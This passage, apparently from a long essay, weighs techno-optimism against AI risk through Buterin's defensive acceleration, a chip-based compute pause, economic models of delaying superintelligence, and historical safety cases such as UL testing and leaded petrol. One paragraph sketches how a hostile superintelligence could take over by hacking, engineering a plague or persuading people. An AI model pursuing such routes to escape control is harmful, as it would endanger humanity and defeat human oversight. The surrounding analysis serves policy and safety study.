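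Buterin's defensive acceleration adds the condition that protective technology should not give more power to central authorities. He thinks safety and decentralisation support each other. *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism* (Nielsen, 2023) quotes Buterin's first essay, which gives Switzerland as an example of a free society that outsiders found easy to trade with and hard to invade. Where attack is easy, Buterin expects constant danger until somebody offers protection and then stays in charge for good.

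His proposal covers four main fields of defence:

- In biology, he wants cleaner indoor air, early detection of viruses in waste water, and vaccines with openly published instructions.
- In computing, he supports formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a program behaves as its specification requires, and sandboxing, which confines a program so that it can do little damage.
- For information, he favours Community Notes, the feature of the social network X that lets users add context to misleading posts, and prediction markets, where people bet on future events and the prices serve as forecasts.
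- For physical safety, his examples include solar panels and batteries, which can keep working when a central supply fails.

Privacy tools support several of these fields. A zero-knowledge proof, for example, lets people show that they are over 18 without revealing their date of birth.

Buterin imagines a pandemic in 2042 to show how the parts could work together. Most buildings already filter their air. A day after scientists identify the virus, people download an update that lets their pocket air testers detect it. The advice is to wear a mask when a tester beeps and to stay at home if infected. Only about 60% of people follow it, but the outbreak ends within two months.

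Air filters and other measures can together stop an outbreak before a vaccine arrives. Suppose each infected person would normally infect three others and air filters cut that to two. If 60% of infected people then stopped passing on the virus, each case would lead to 0.8 new ones on average, and the outbreak would shrink. But if each person still infected five others after filtering, the same 60% reduction would leave two new infections per case, and the outbreak would keep growing until a vaccine arrived.

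This scenario is far more attractive than the freedom tag because nobody has to find the attacker or watch the whole population. Buterin also argues that tools for survival often improve ordinary life. Research on how viruses persist in the body might help people with Long Covid and, much more speculatively, slow ageing. To that extent, an optimist can put protection first without giving up much progress.

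### Stopgaps if there is little time

Buterin's most persuasive critics were concerned with AI safety. They argued that AGI might be three years away and superintelligence another three, which would leave too little time to build all these defences. They concluded that people would also have to slow down the dangerous work. Buterin had offered no specific way to do that in 2023, so in January 2025 he proposed two.

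He would begin with legal liability. He prefers to hold users responsible for harm they cause with AI, because they decide how to use it. But many users could never pay for a disaster, so he would extend liability to the companies that build AI or provide it as a service. He also suggests holding people liable if an AI takes over their equipment and causes catastrophic harm with it. The owner of a laboratory would then have a reason to secure it against any attacker.

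Liability could encourage people to build defences early by making them fear having to pay for harm later, but no company could pay for the death of a large part of humanity. Governments also tend to exempt their own armed forces from safety rules, and Buterin thinks armed forces are the most likely to cause a superintelligence catastrophe.

If liability were not enough, he would want the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for one or two years. New industrial AI hardware would contain a chip that let it run only if it received signatures each week from three major international bodies, at least one of them with no military ties. The signatures would apply to all machines at once, so no government could quietly exempt its own.

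This design makes a pause easy to start, since any one of the three bodies could stop nearly all large-scale AI by refusing to sign. A body could also do so by mistake, or under pressure from a government seeking a concession. A pause would also harm hospitals and power companies that had come to rely on AI. Machines built before the rule would lack the chip, so the scheme would take years to become effective unless owners replaced them. It also fits poorly with Buterin's distrust of central control, though he limits that problem by leaving out consumer devices.

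Buterin calls both measures temporary. He thinks a laptop will probably be able to do in five years what a supercomputer can do today. Von Neumann estimated that military secrecy lasts about as long. A pause is therefore valuable mainly for the defences, safety research and agreements that people complete during it.

### Ngo's science of values

Ngo thinks techno-optimism was right for almost all of human history but is the wrong philosophy for this century. Technology has made wars larger, allowed cruelty on the scale of factory farms, and made civilisation more vulnerable to accidents and malice. He would still be a techno-optimist if these were the only problems, because he thinks people might manage to cope with them. AI changes his mind because it could magnify all three dangers and might also acquire values of its own.

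Ngo proposes replacing techno-optimism with what he calls techno-humanism, a name Crawford also uses for his own philosophy. He wants people to apply scientific methods to their values and to how technology can serve them. Researchers would study what motivates AI systems, test new forms of voting and debate online, and develop ways to check the knowledge AI produces. Ngo is encouraged by economics and evolutionary biology, which explained very complicated systems with a few central ideas.

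Ngo also challenges techno-optimists to have more faith in growth. Long-term growth has continued despite many bad policies, and AI is likely to speed up innovation even if its developers go more slowly. He thinks some delay is therefore tolerable, but a loss of control could not be undone. This is a good reply to Andreessen's fear of stagnation, but it does not answer his claim about people who will die in the meantime. Ngo accepts that millions could die because of a delay. He also warns that leaders have used appeals to humanity's whole future to justify atrocities.

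His research programme would be worth having under almost any view of AI, but it would not tell people what to do if powerful AI arrived before the research succeeded. Better knowledge of what people value would not settle conflicts between them either. A government could also use that knowledge to manipulate its citizens, so the study of values may be as open to misuse as other sciences.

### Telling defence from attack, and paying for it

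Defensive acceleration depends on identifying technologies that are better for protecting people than for harming them. Air filters clearly qualify, but vaccines are a less clear case, because a state that had vaccinated its own soldiers could release a virus at less risk to itself. Some virus research intended to prevent pandemics could start one. Kevin Owocki supports the approach in *d/acc Ecosystem* but lists deciding which technologies count as defensive among its hard problems.

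Von Neumann doubted that anyone could separate useful techniques from harmful ones. This is a strong objection to a ban, which has to separate them permanently in every field, but a weaker objection to Buterin, who can start with the clear cases and leave the doubtful ones alone. AI is the most important doubtful case. A model that finds flaws in software helps whoever uses it first, whether defenders or attackers, which is the reasoning behind restricted releases of models that are good at hacking.

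Protective technology also needs funding. Nielsen observes that safety is often a public good that markets undersupply, and that Buterin's first essay does not explain how to change this. Clean air in an office, for example, protects everyone there, including people who contribute nothing, so each person has a reason to let others pay.

Buterin has since put more weight on new ways of funding public goods. One is quadratic funding, in which a shared pool tops up private donations. Under the basic formula, a project receives the square of the sum of the square roots of its donations. If 100 people give $1 each, the project gets $10,000, but if one person gives $100, it gets $100. This rewards broad support, but critics say it becomes a popularity contest and underfunds essential work that few people notice.

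His newer method, deep funding, asks jurors easier questions, such as which of two projects contributed more to a third. AI models then estimate the answers to the questions the jurors did not consider, and the system favours the models that best match the jurors' judgements. This could help divide money among projects, but somebody must still supply it. Owocki (2026), in *The d/acc Ecosystem*, argues that d/acc needs both careful vetting of projects and the capital to support them.

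Buterin once proposed letting donors pay to reduce a project's funding, and many people hated the idea. He concluded that decentralised groups are much worse at responding to harm than at rewarding good work, and noted that even very democratic organisations often leave decisions about harm to a central board. Differential development involves both supporting protective projects and stopping harmful ones. His methods may speed up the development of air filters without much central power, but they are unlikely to stop a company from building a dangerous AI system.

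### Whether defence can keep up

Defence does not have to stop every attack if it also limits the damage. Suppose people make ten attempts a year to cause a catastrophe. A defence that stopped 99% of them would still let one through every ten years on average, which would be far too often if each success ruined civilisation. But if air filters and rapid testing kept a successful attack to a few thousand infections, society could recover and improve its defences.

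General defences are especially valuable because they do not depend on knowing the threat. An air filter works against a virus nobody has seen before, while scientists have to identify a virus before they can make a vaccine for it. But installing filters in most buildings could take years, and an AI system might help someone design a virus in days. People would therefore have to pay for much of this protection before they knew whether they needed it.

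The prospects for defence also differ by field. Defenders can fix a software flaw once and send the fix to millions of machines, although many old machines never receive it. Nobody can update human bodies as easily, and there may be no practical shelter from a large enough explosion. An attacker can choose the weakest field, so excellent computer security would not save a society that had neglected its defences against disease. Ngo admits that nobody can predict whether new technology will favour attack or defence overall. Buterin has shown that better defence is possible in several fields, but not that it will keep up with attack in all of them.

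Buterin considers how a hostile superintelligence could take over. It might hack computers, create a plague, or persuade people to trust it or to distrust one another, and his fields of defence include a response to each. These defences would make a takeover harder for any system and might stop one only somewhat more capable than people, but a superintelligence could look for a route that nobody had defended. People might also have to rely on AI to run their defences fast enough, and that AI would also have to be aligned. Defensive acceleration is therefore more convincing as protection against human misuse and weaker AI than as a substitute for alignment.

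As well as promoting defensive technology, Buterin wants developers to build AI as tools for now, rather than as highly autonomous agents, and later to connect people to computers more and more closely, until superintelligence is a combination of the two. He fears that without this merger, civilisations in which people insist on giving the orders would lose to those that let AI lead. Nielsen finds this fear plausible but too sweeping, because computers play chess far better than people yet show no sign of taking over the world championship. The example is only partly reassuring, because chess organisers can exclude computers, while an army or a company that did so might lose to one that did not.

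### Buterin and Verdon in 2026

Buterin and Verdon debated these positions in a16z crypto's *Vitalik Buterin vs Beff Jezos* (2026), a podcast episode from Andreessen's investment firm that first aired on 25 March. a16z reposted it in April as *Who Controls AI Acceleration?* (2026). According to Coinlive, Buterin said that he did not oppose AGI but thought it would be safer in eight years than in four, and that he would accept a four-year delay but not a 400-year one.

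According to *Can Decentralized Tech Stop AI's Power Monopoly?*, Verdon replies that broad, competitive progress spreads power faster than rules or technical designs can concentrate it. The article also reports the accelerationist worry that slowing down to build safeguards may let less scrupulous rivals pull ahead. It then raises a difficulty for both men. The most advanced AI depends on chips from a handful of companies, and neither blockchains nor competition between software firms has changed that. The early internet also spread power widely before a few large platforms took much of it.

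Even if Verdon is right that competition spreads power, it would also increase the danger from individuals, because more people would have dangerous abilities that they might misuse. Bostrom's surveillance would reduce that danger by concentrating power, which Verdon fears. Buterin's approach is the most promising of the three because it tries to make technology safe to share widely. But it needs defences that people have only begun to build, and the extra four years could help a lot in building them.

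In the debate, Buterin doubted that humanity could choose the slower path. The heads of the largest AI companies have since endorsed a slower pace, which makes that choice somewhat more realistic than it looked in March, but it still depends on whether they can trust one another.

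## Formal models of growth, delay and irreversible loss

Buterin would rather have AGI in eight years than in four. Whether the extra years are worth having depends on what people lose by waiting and what they learn in the meantime. Economists and philosophers have built mathematical models of this choice. Some imply that we should wait for decades, and others imply that we should launch at once despite a high risk of extinction. A few simple assumptions account for most of the difference.

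### The value of keeping a choice open

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, studied decisions such as whether to flood a valley for a dam. A government that waits can still flood the valley later, but it cannot restore the valley after flooding it. If the government expects to learn more about what the valley is worth, it is a mistake to treat today's best estimate as final. Leaving the valley alone has option value because it lets the government use what it learns. Waiting can therefore be better even when building now has a positive expected value.

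An invented example shows how large the effect can be. Launching a technology now brings a gain of 10, unless the design is dangerous, in which case it causes a permanent loss of 100. The probability of a dangerous design is p. Waiting cuts the gain to 9, but tests during the wait catch a dangerous design 80% of the time, and its makers then drop it and end up with zero. The expected values are:

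- Launching now: 10(1 − p) − 100p = 10 − 110p
- Waiting: 9(1 − p) − 0.2 × 100p = 9 − 29p

Launching now has a positive expected value as long as p is below 10/110, or 9.1%. But waiting is worth more when p exceeds 1/81, or 1.2%. At a risk of 5%, launching now is worth 4.5 and waiting is worth 7.55. A developer who asked only whether launching had a positive expected value would launch, and would give up the extra 3.05 expected from waiting.

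Two changes to the assumptions weaken the case for waiting:

| Assumption | Launching now | Waiting | When waiting beats launching now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent loss of 100; tests catch 80% of dangerous designs | 10 − 110p | 9 − 29p | p above 1.2% |
| People can undo the harm, so they lose only 10; tests catch 80% | 10 − 20p | 9 − 11p | p above 11.1% |
| Permanent loss of 100; waiting teaches nothing | 10 − 110p | 9 − 109p | Never |

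A risk-focused reader can cite the first row, where even a 2% chance of permanent disaster justifies giving up a tenth of the benefits. A constructive optimist can point out that most technologies belong in the second row, where launching and then making repairs is usually better. The optimist can also cite the third row against a halt without any safety research. But if p is above 9.1% in that row, the best choice is not to launch at all.

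With a permanent loss of 100, waiting can be the best choice only if the tests catch more than 10% of dangerous designs. Below that, the best choice is either to launch immediately or to give up the technology. If the tests also wrongly rejected one in ten safe designs, waiting would become the better choice at 2.3% instead of 1.2%.

### How much risk growth and longer lives could justify

The economist Charles Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, imagines an AI that makes consumption grow at a rate g but carries a probability δ of killing everyone in each year of use. People should keep using it while the extra growth is worth more than the lives at risk, and stop when

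v(c) = g/δ

where v(c) is the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption. Jones values a year of life in the United States at about $250,000 and consumption at about $40,000 per person, so v is about 6. It rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose by dying and gain less from each extra dollar.

Suppose AI raises growth to 10% a year and carries a 1% yearly risk of extinction. The ratio g/δ is then 10, so people should use the AI until v has risen from 6 to 10. How long this takes depends on γ, the curvature of utility, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If γ is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being, and people should use the AI for 40 years. This would make them 55 times richer but carry a one-in-three chance of extinction. If γ is 2, they should stop after four and a half years, with consumption up by 57%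 and a total risk of 4%. If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, the ratio is only 5, which is below the starting v of 6, so they should not use the AI at all.

The results differ so much because well-being has a ceiling when γ is above 1. With γ at 2, on a scale where death is 0 and the average American life today is 6, the ceiling is 7, so even infinite wealth would add only one point.

Jones's second model replaces the yearly risk with a one-time gamble, in which AI either kills everyone immediately or brings lasting benefits. If incomes would otherwise stay flat, a jump from 6 to 7 would justify a risk of one in seven, or about 14%. But ordinary growth of 2% a year would bring part of that gain anyway, which halves the acceptable risk to about 7%.

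Longer lives make a much bigger difference. The table gives the highest one-time risk of extinction worth taking in this model. In the last two rows, AI also halves the yearly death rate from 1% to 0.5%, which doubles life expectancy to 200 years.

| What AI brings if it succeeds | γ = 1.01 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of 10% a year | 35% | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| Infinite consumption at once | 93% | 7.1% | 2.6% |
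| Growth of 10% a year and half the death rate | 57% | 29% | 26.5% |
| Infinite consumption and half the death rate | 95% | 30% | 27% |

An extra year of life does not hit the ceiling on utility as extra wealth does. With γ at 2, halving the death rate would justify a risk of about 26% even if AI added nothing to growth. The best economic argument for accepting danger from AI is therefore its medical benefit. The model gives more support to Andreessen's claim that delay causes deaths than to his hopes for material abundance.

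If AI brings only wealth, giving more weight to future generations pushes the acceptable risk towards zero, because the whole future is at stake. But if AI also halves the death rate, the same change can raise the acceptable risk above 90%, since all those future people would live longer too. This second result assumes that, without AI, the death rate would stay at 1% for ever. If ordinary medicine would halve it within a few centuries, AI would only bring the benefit forward, and a planner who cared about the distant future would have little reason to accept the risk.

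Jones acknowledges that his models leave out the possibility of delaying AI until it is safer. Houlden added the option to pause in "The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk", a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, but reported in August 2025 that the code had contained an error. With the corrected code, pausing is the best choice in some cases where the original results did not show it to be.

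People could also spend money on reducing the risk. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, compares AI with Covid. The United States gave up about 4% of GDP in reduced economic activity to address a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%, and many experts think the risk from AI over the next decade is at least as large. American policymakers value a life at around $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than annual GDP per person. If that risk were spread over 20 years, avoiding it could justify spending 5% of GDP a year.

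That figure assumes the spending eliminates the entire 1% risk. If it removed only half, it would be worth half as much. In most of the cases Jones models, spending at least 1% of GDP a year is justified even if the welfare of future generations is given no weight. A constructive optimist can easily accept this result, because it supports a large effort to reduce the risk without requiring anyone to give up AI.

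### Adopting a technology while learning about it

Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model an economy with many sectors that can each adopt a new technology while people learn how dangerous it is. In their model, the best adoption path is gradual and typically convex, starting slowly and then speeding up. Limited use keeps the damage small if the technology turns out to be dangerous, and people can expand its use as they become more confident. Jones notes that in this model it can be best to adopt later if the damage is partly irreversible.

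Faster expected growth from a technology can be a reason to adopt it more slowly, if the possible damage is large and rises in proportion to the technology's productivity. For example, an AI that could run a country's electricity grid would save more than one that ran a single power station, but it could also black out the country. Firms that do not bear all of the damage will not follow the best adoption path on their own. Applying one rule to every sector helps but is usually not enough, because a rule strict enough for power grids would be needlessly strict for restaurant bookings.

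Gradual adoption protects people only if the harm depends on how widely they use the technology. A faulty medical program in ten hospitals does less damage than the same program in a thousand. A misaligned superintelligence might be able to cause just as much harm from one data centre, in which case keeping it out of most industries would not help much.

The economist Joshua Gans finds that in many scenarios, holding people liable after harm occurs works better than restricting a technology beforehand. This supports Buterin's use of liability, but only for harms that society survives and those responsible can pay for.

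Slowing research may also delay AI by less than people expect. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) gives a formula relating the date of an AI milestone to the share of resources devoted to reaching it. Suppose those resources double every year, progress is proportional to them, and AI would reach the milestone in four years at full speed. Halving the share would postpone the milestone by only about one year, because one more doubling makes up for the loss. Holding the resources at their present level would postpone it by more than 17 years. A cap on total computing power, as in Buterin's emergency proposal, could therefore delay the milestone far longer than a promise to divert a fixed share of that power to safety.

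### Growth that raises risk and then lowers it

All these models treat the world without AI as fairly safe. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) drop this assumption because people already have nuclear weapons and can engineer diseases. They cite an estimate that natural disasters have less than a one-in-870,000 chance of ending humanity each year, so nearly all the danger they consider comes from technology.

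In a simple model, the hazard rate depends only on how advanced technology is. Adding up the hazard over all future years gives the cumulative risk X, and the chance that civilisation survives is e^(−X). If progress stopped when the hazard was 0.1% a year, civilisation would have a 37% chance of lasting 1,000 years and almost no chance of lasting 10,000. People can survive in the long run only if the hazard eventually falls towards zero.

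If more advanced technology will bring safety, faster progress reduces the time people spend in danger. For example, a stage that lasts 100 years with a 0.2% risk of catastrophe each year carries a total risk of 18%. If people get through it in 50 years, the total risk is 9.5%. If technology will never bring safety, catastrophe is certain at any speed, so going faster does not make survival less likely.

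This does not show that the hazard will fall. Trammell and Aschenbrenner offer an economic reason to expect it, which is that richer people are willing to give up more for safety. In their second model, the hazard rate is

δ = δ̄ × A^α × x^β

where A is the most that people could consume with their technology, x is the fraction of this that they choose to consume, and δ̄ is a constant. They give up the rest to make the world safer, for instance by detecting pandemics or banning a risky process. The model requires β to be greater than both α and 1, and α to be positive. If α is 1 and β is 2, a society whose technology improves fourfold can give up half of its possible consumption, still consume twice as much as before, and face the same hazard. If it gives up more than half, the hazard falls.

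A poor society prefers consumption to safety, so the hazard it faces rises as technology advances. Once people are rich enough, they spend so much on safety that the hazard falls. Economists call this rise and fall a Kuznets curve. If existential risk follows this curve, constructive optimists have a good argument that growth helps pay for survival.

The philosopher David Thorstad criticised an earlier version of this argument from 2020. *Summary: High risk, low reward* explains that this version assumed risk comes from consumption, whereas the most worrying risks plausibly come from new technology. If so, richer people would not necessarily become safer by consuming less. In the 2024 model the hazard depends directly on technology, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe this answers the criticism. But the argument still requires someone to choose safety measures well. The model assumes a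 planner who weighs consumption against danger for the whole of society, and competing AI companies are a poor substitute for such a planner.

Faster technological growth can also increase the risk. Suppose safety measures improve over time regardless of how fast technology grows, so that the hazard equals the level of technology divided by the square of the time elapsed. If technology grows slowly enough, the cumulative risk is finite and civilisation may survive, but faster growth can make the cumulative risk infinite and survival impossible. Alignment could fit this model if it depends on a small research field that grows more slowly than AI's capabilities.

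The argument also concerns technological progress as a whole. Accelerating AI without improving vaccines, alignment and government is a different policy and could have the opposite effect.

Some risks come from developing a new technology rather than from living with it. If each new experiment carries a fixed chance of catastrophe, running it sooner doesn't change that chance, and the only way to avoid it is never to run the experiment. The risk from building superintelligence looks more like this kind. If safety research can improve the odds beforehand, there is a reason to delay building it even if faster growth is generally safer.

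In a revised version of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the growth rate with the lowest risk is typically positive and may be high. Like Deutsch's reply to calls to slow down, this conclusion is a much stronger argument against a general halt than against delaying superintelligence alone.

### Whose lives count

Bostrom has twice analysed what is lost by delaying technology, with nearly opposite results. *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) counted everyone who might ever live. Advanced technology could support an enormous number of happy people across the reachable universe, so each year of delay prevents a vast number of good lives. Bostrom still concluded that utilitarians should maximise the chance of reaching that future rather than try to reach it sooner. If civilisation could flourish for a billion years, a year's delay would lose about a billionth of its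 future, while cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would save a hundredth. On those figures, the cut would justify a delay of up to ten million years.

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, counts only people who are alive now. About 170,000 people die every day, and he compares superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. He assumes that the average person has 40 years left, and that a successful superintelligence would keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that it kills everyone, launching it now lengthens the average life when

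(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any risk below 97%. If better medicine added only 20 years to life, the limit would be 33%.

That calculation compares launching now with never launching. When Bostrom allows for waiting, the best delay is

t = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

Here p₀ is the risk of catastrophe today and r is the rate at which safety work reduces it. The yearly chance of dying is m₀ before a successful launch and m₁ after it. If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, people should launch at once. Bostrom sets m₀ at one in 40.

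The same formula leads to very different recommendations if the aim is for humanity to survive. The calculation then leaves out individual deaths, and the drawback of waiting is the chance that something else destroys humanity first. In the right-hand column of the table, that chance is assumed to be 0.1% a year until a successful launch removes it. Both columns start with a 20% risk from AI.

| Yearly cut in AI risk from safety work | Best wait for people now alive | Best wait for humanity's survival |
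|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | 79 years |
| 10% | 8 months | 29 years |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 7 years |
| 90% | 1.3 years | 2.7 years |

Both columns are based on the same assumptions about AI. They differ because a person is far more likely to die in a given year than humanity is to die out. The right-hand column is sensitive to the background hazard. If that hazard were 1% a year, the wait in the second row would fall from 29 years to about eight.

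*A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) also weighs the risk from AI against other threats to humanity. Binder was surprised at how easily it could be rational to accept a risk of a few percent, and adds that selfish people who value their own survival should accept even larger risks. Sharing safety techniques with them may therefore not always reduce the danger, since they might respond by launching AGI sooner.

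Bostrom's short waits also depend on a questionable simplification. He converts 40 years of remaining life into a constant 2.5% chance of dying each year, starting now. But about 170,000 people die each day, or 62 million a year, which is roughly 0.8% of the world's population. Most people alive today are young enough to survive a moderate delay. With a death rate of 0.8%, the formula gives a wait of about 11 years in the second row, where Bostrom has eight months. The correct figure would be somewhat lower because the death rate of people now alive will rise as they age, but a delay of several years could still be in their interests.

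Bostrom tests other assumptions in the same case, with a 20% risk of extinction that falls by a tenth each year. Discounting future years by 3% lengthens the optimal wait from eight months to 2.6 years. If life after superintelligence would also be twice as good, the optimal wait falls to zero. Adding a mild aversion to risk raises it to about a year, when launching would still carry an 18% chance of extinction.

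His more detailed model assumes that researchers can study an AGI much better once it exists, so the risk then falls at a rate of 70% a year for about four months and 25% a year for the following year, before progress slows. In many cases, the best plan is to reach AGI quickly and then pause for some months or a few years before deploying it fully, which he summarises as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The pause has option value because it comes when people learn the most by waiting.

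A late pause is hard to arrange. Bostrom prefers the leading developer to use up its lead on safety, but he notes that any current lead is only a few months. He thinks a government moratorium could push AI development into military programmes or become permanent. If chips kept improving during a pause, AI might also advance dangerously fast when the pause ended. For these reasons, he says his results do not by themselves support any particular policy.

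In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström finds this disclaimer inadequate. Häggström cares about future generations and says that most people do not value their own lifespans as the model assumes. The paper argues that the average person would probably reject the whole idea if asked what chance of being killed by AI in 2030 they would accept for the prospect of living to 1,000. Häggström also objects that Bostrom says nothing about consent, and thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before developers build superintelligence.

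A participant in the forum discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* adds that, by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have staked everything on a slim chance of immortality. In the simplest version of the model, a 3% chance of success would have been enough. Bostrom replies that he does not endorse counting only existing people as the correct view overall, but thinks it may be part of a more plausible view, so its implications are worth knowing.

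That is fair, but what it leaves out has a large effect. Jones makes a similar choice when he treats a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population. Most people would see a difference, since the survivors in the second case could have children and rebuild. Anyone who gives that difference substantial weight will want to wait longer than is optimal in these models.

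### Probabilities and the pace of learning

None of the models can supply the probabilities its results depend on. Jones says that his yearly risks of 1% and 2% are "completely made up", yet when γ is 1, raising the risk from 1% to 2% changes the best choice in his model from using AI for 40 years to not using it at all. He also told Gilson (2026) that he could not say exactly how much money people should spend on safety. A model can still show which disagreements about probability matter. In the worked example, an optimist who puts the risk at 3% and a critic who puts it at 8% should make the same choice, but they should choose differently if their estimates are 0.5% and 3%.

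Whether waiting brings knowledge is just as uncertain. Bostrom assumes his rates of safety progress, and nobody has measured how much a year of alignment research reduces the chance of catastrophe. The rate may also depend on how people wait. If researchers learn mainly by studying more capable systems, a complete halt would slow them down, and a gradual advance with long pauses for testing would teach them more. If the main obstacle is a lack of theory or researchers, the field could make progress without building more capable systems.

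Tests may also miss much of the danger. In Bostrom's model, a system with a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe passes each test four times out of five, so one good result is weak evidence of safety. Bostrom also stresses that testing is useful only if the people in charge are willing and able to act on the results. If a company would launch its system whatever the tests found, waiting would be worth only 9 − 109p in the worked example, the same as if it had learned nothing from them.

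## What the historical record of technology shows

People usually look to history to estimate the probabilities that formal models leave open. Many technologies that people feared turned out well, and when a technology did cause harm, people usually found the cause and reduced the harm. Optimists infer that AI will probably follow the same course. This record is impressive, but it includes only dangers that people survived.

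### The broad trends

Pinker relies on long-term trends in how people live, and recent figures mostly support him. According to Our World in Data's *Life expectancy*, average life expectancy worldwide rose from 32 years in 1900 to 73 in 2023, with gains at every age. INED's *All countries* gives a UN projection of 73.8 years for 2026. UNICEF's *Levels & Trends in Child Mortality* (2026) reports that the death rate of children under five has fallen by 60% since 1990, though 4.9 million still died in 2024.

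Extreme poverty now means living on less than $3 a day. Mahler (2026), in *Extreme Poverty*, estimates that about 60% of people lived that way in 1950 and about 10% do today. The 1950 figure is rough because few countries ran surveys then and Mahler works backwards from economic growth. The number of people in extreme poverty fell from about 2.3 billion in 1990 to 811 million in 2026, according to the World Bank's *Poverty*.

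Progress against both child deaths and extreme poverty has slowed. The death rate of young children fell by 3.9% a year between 2000 and 2015 but has fallen by only 1.5% a year since. The World Bank's *Poverty, Prosperity, and Planet Report* (2026) finds that the share of people in extreme poverty has not changed since 2019. If countries stay on their present paths, Mahler expects that share to rise to about 15% by 2050, partly because populations are growing fastest in poor countries.

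The differences between countries are good evidence that results depend on effort. A young child in the most dangerous country is 57 times as likely to die as one in the safest. On current trends, 27.3 million children under five will die between 2025 and 2030, but only 9.9 million would if every country matched the average for rich ones. The tools to prevent these deaths already exist, according to UN IGME's *Levels and trends in child mortality* (2026). But many countries lack the clinics, money or peace to use them. Mahler likewise finds that 33 of the 43 countries not on course to cut extreme poverty to 10% by 2050 suffer from conflict, bad economic management or serious corruption.

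None of these trends measures the risks people took. Life expectancy dropped sharply during China's Great Leap Forward, the AIDS epidemic and Covid, and recovered each time. But a graph of life expectancy would look the same today whether the Cold War had carried a 20% chance of nuclear war or none.

### Fears that faded

*The Techno-Humanist Compass*, an excerpt from Hoffman and Greg Beato's 2025 book *Superagency*, lists technologies that people once feared. Critics said the printing press would spread heresy and weaken the clergy, and that the car was destroying family life. In 1961 labour experts told *Time* that automation would keep adding to the "permanently unemployed", but American unemployment was lower when Hoffman wrote than in 1961.

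Some of those critics were right about what would happen. The printing press did spread heresy and weaken the clergy, and most people now think the change was worth it. The list also leaves out fears that proved justified, such as those about leaded petrol. A fair test would take everything informed people feared in, say, 1925 and count how much came true.

Hoffman and Beato propose "iterative deployment", OpenAI's name for releasing a technology early and changing it in response to what happens. They want billions of people to experiment with AI because they think no expert or regulator can plan its future. Broad early use should expose faults that a developer working alone would miss, ideally while the systems are too weak for those faults to do much damage. Hoffman has a financial interest in this conclusion, as a Microsoft director, an early funder of OpenAI and an investor in other AI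 companies. He acknowledges that some people will dismiss his optimism as hype, but says his work has let him see the progress first-hand.

Early use of a product can help correct its harms only if those harms are visible, users can trace them to their cause, and somebody can then change or withdraw the product. The history of particular technologies shows how often those conditions hold.

### Three repairs

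Crawford describes three cases in which engineers and scientists dealt with the dangers of new technology. In the late nineteenth century, American fire insurers were losing heavily on buildings they had thought safe, and some suspected arson. By the early 1890s, the insurers had traced the fires to exposed wiring and badly made electrical products. They sponsored Underwriters Laboratories (UL), which tested products and labeled those that passed.

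UL's staff bent and stretched wires, soaked them in water to check for current leaks, and tested whether appliances could withstand misuse by careless owners and "mischievous boys". One cheap toaster was in flames after six minutes. They also inspected factories and bought goods in ordinary shops, so a manufacturer could not pass by sending in one good sample. By 1923 they had tested more than 35,000 types of electrical appliance. Buyers would pay more for a product with UL's label, which gave manufacturers a reason to pay for the tests.

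Crawford does not give the rate of electrical fires before and after UL, so the size of its effect is unclear. He reports that arson now causes more fires than either appliances or electronics. The case also partly counters Hoffman's argument, since before products reached people's homes, UL's testers found many of the faults that broad use would have exposed.

Drug testing took longer to develop. In 1902 government researchers studying food additives fed borax, formaldehyde and other preservatives to twelve young men, known as the Poison Squad, and recorded their symptoms. In 1937 a toxic medicine killed over 100 Americans before officials could seize the remaining supplies. A law passed the next year required companies to test drugs for safety before selling them, but nobody yet had a good method for doing so.

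Scientists at the Food and Drug Administration spent about two decades working out how to test drugs reliably for safety. In their 1959 guidelines, they told researchers to find the dose that killed half of a group of animals, since this is easier to reproduce than the smallest fatal dose. They called for tests on at least three species, one of them not a rodent, and for up to a year of study in rats if people would take the drug regularly. Researchers with no other basis for estimating the fatal dose in humans were to assume that people were as sensitive as the most sensitive species. Governments could similarly require safety tests for AI before anyone knows how to make them reliable.

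The third case is smog. A medical journal warned about car exhaust in 1923, and by 1943 the air in Los Angeles was making people weep and cough. In 1954 the engineer Eugene Houdry, who had helped develop modern oil refining, demonstrated a device that used a catalyst to turn exhaust gases into carbon dioxide and water. Strict laws followed in the 1960s, and catalytic converters were standard on new American cars by 1975.

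These early converters removed hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide by adding oxygen to them, but removing nitrogen oxides requires taking oxygen away. To do both at once, engineers used an oxygen sensor in the exhaust and a computer to keep the mixture of air and fuel within a very narrow range. By the early 1980s, emissions of nitrogen oxides were 76% below 1960s levels, and emissions of hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide were 96% below. These percentages match the federal limits for new cars, so the air improved more slowly, as drivers replaced their old cars.

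Crawford cites Waymo, which tested its self-driving cars extensively before wide use, as evidence that people now look for dangers earlier. One study found that the cars caused 92% fewer injuries than human drivers. By contrast, the American death rate per vehicle in 1913 was about twenty times today's.

### Corrections that came late or needed luck

Leaded petrol is the clearest case of a technology whose early use failed to expose a fault. Thomas Midgley, an engineer at General Motors, discovered in 1921 that a lead compound stopped engines from knocking, and petrol containing it went on sale in 1923. Doctors already knew that lead was poisonous. Five workers at a New Jersey refinery died in October 1924, and the physiologist Yandell Henderson warned that lead would build up in people so gradually that nearly every car would use leaded petrol before the public noticed. In 1926 a government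 committee found no good reason for a ban but asked for more research, and the industry then paid for most of it.

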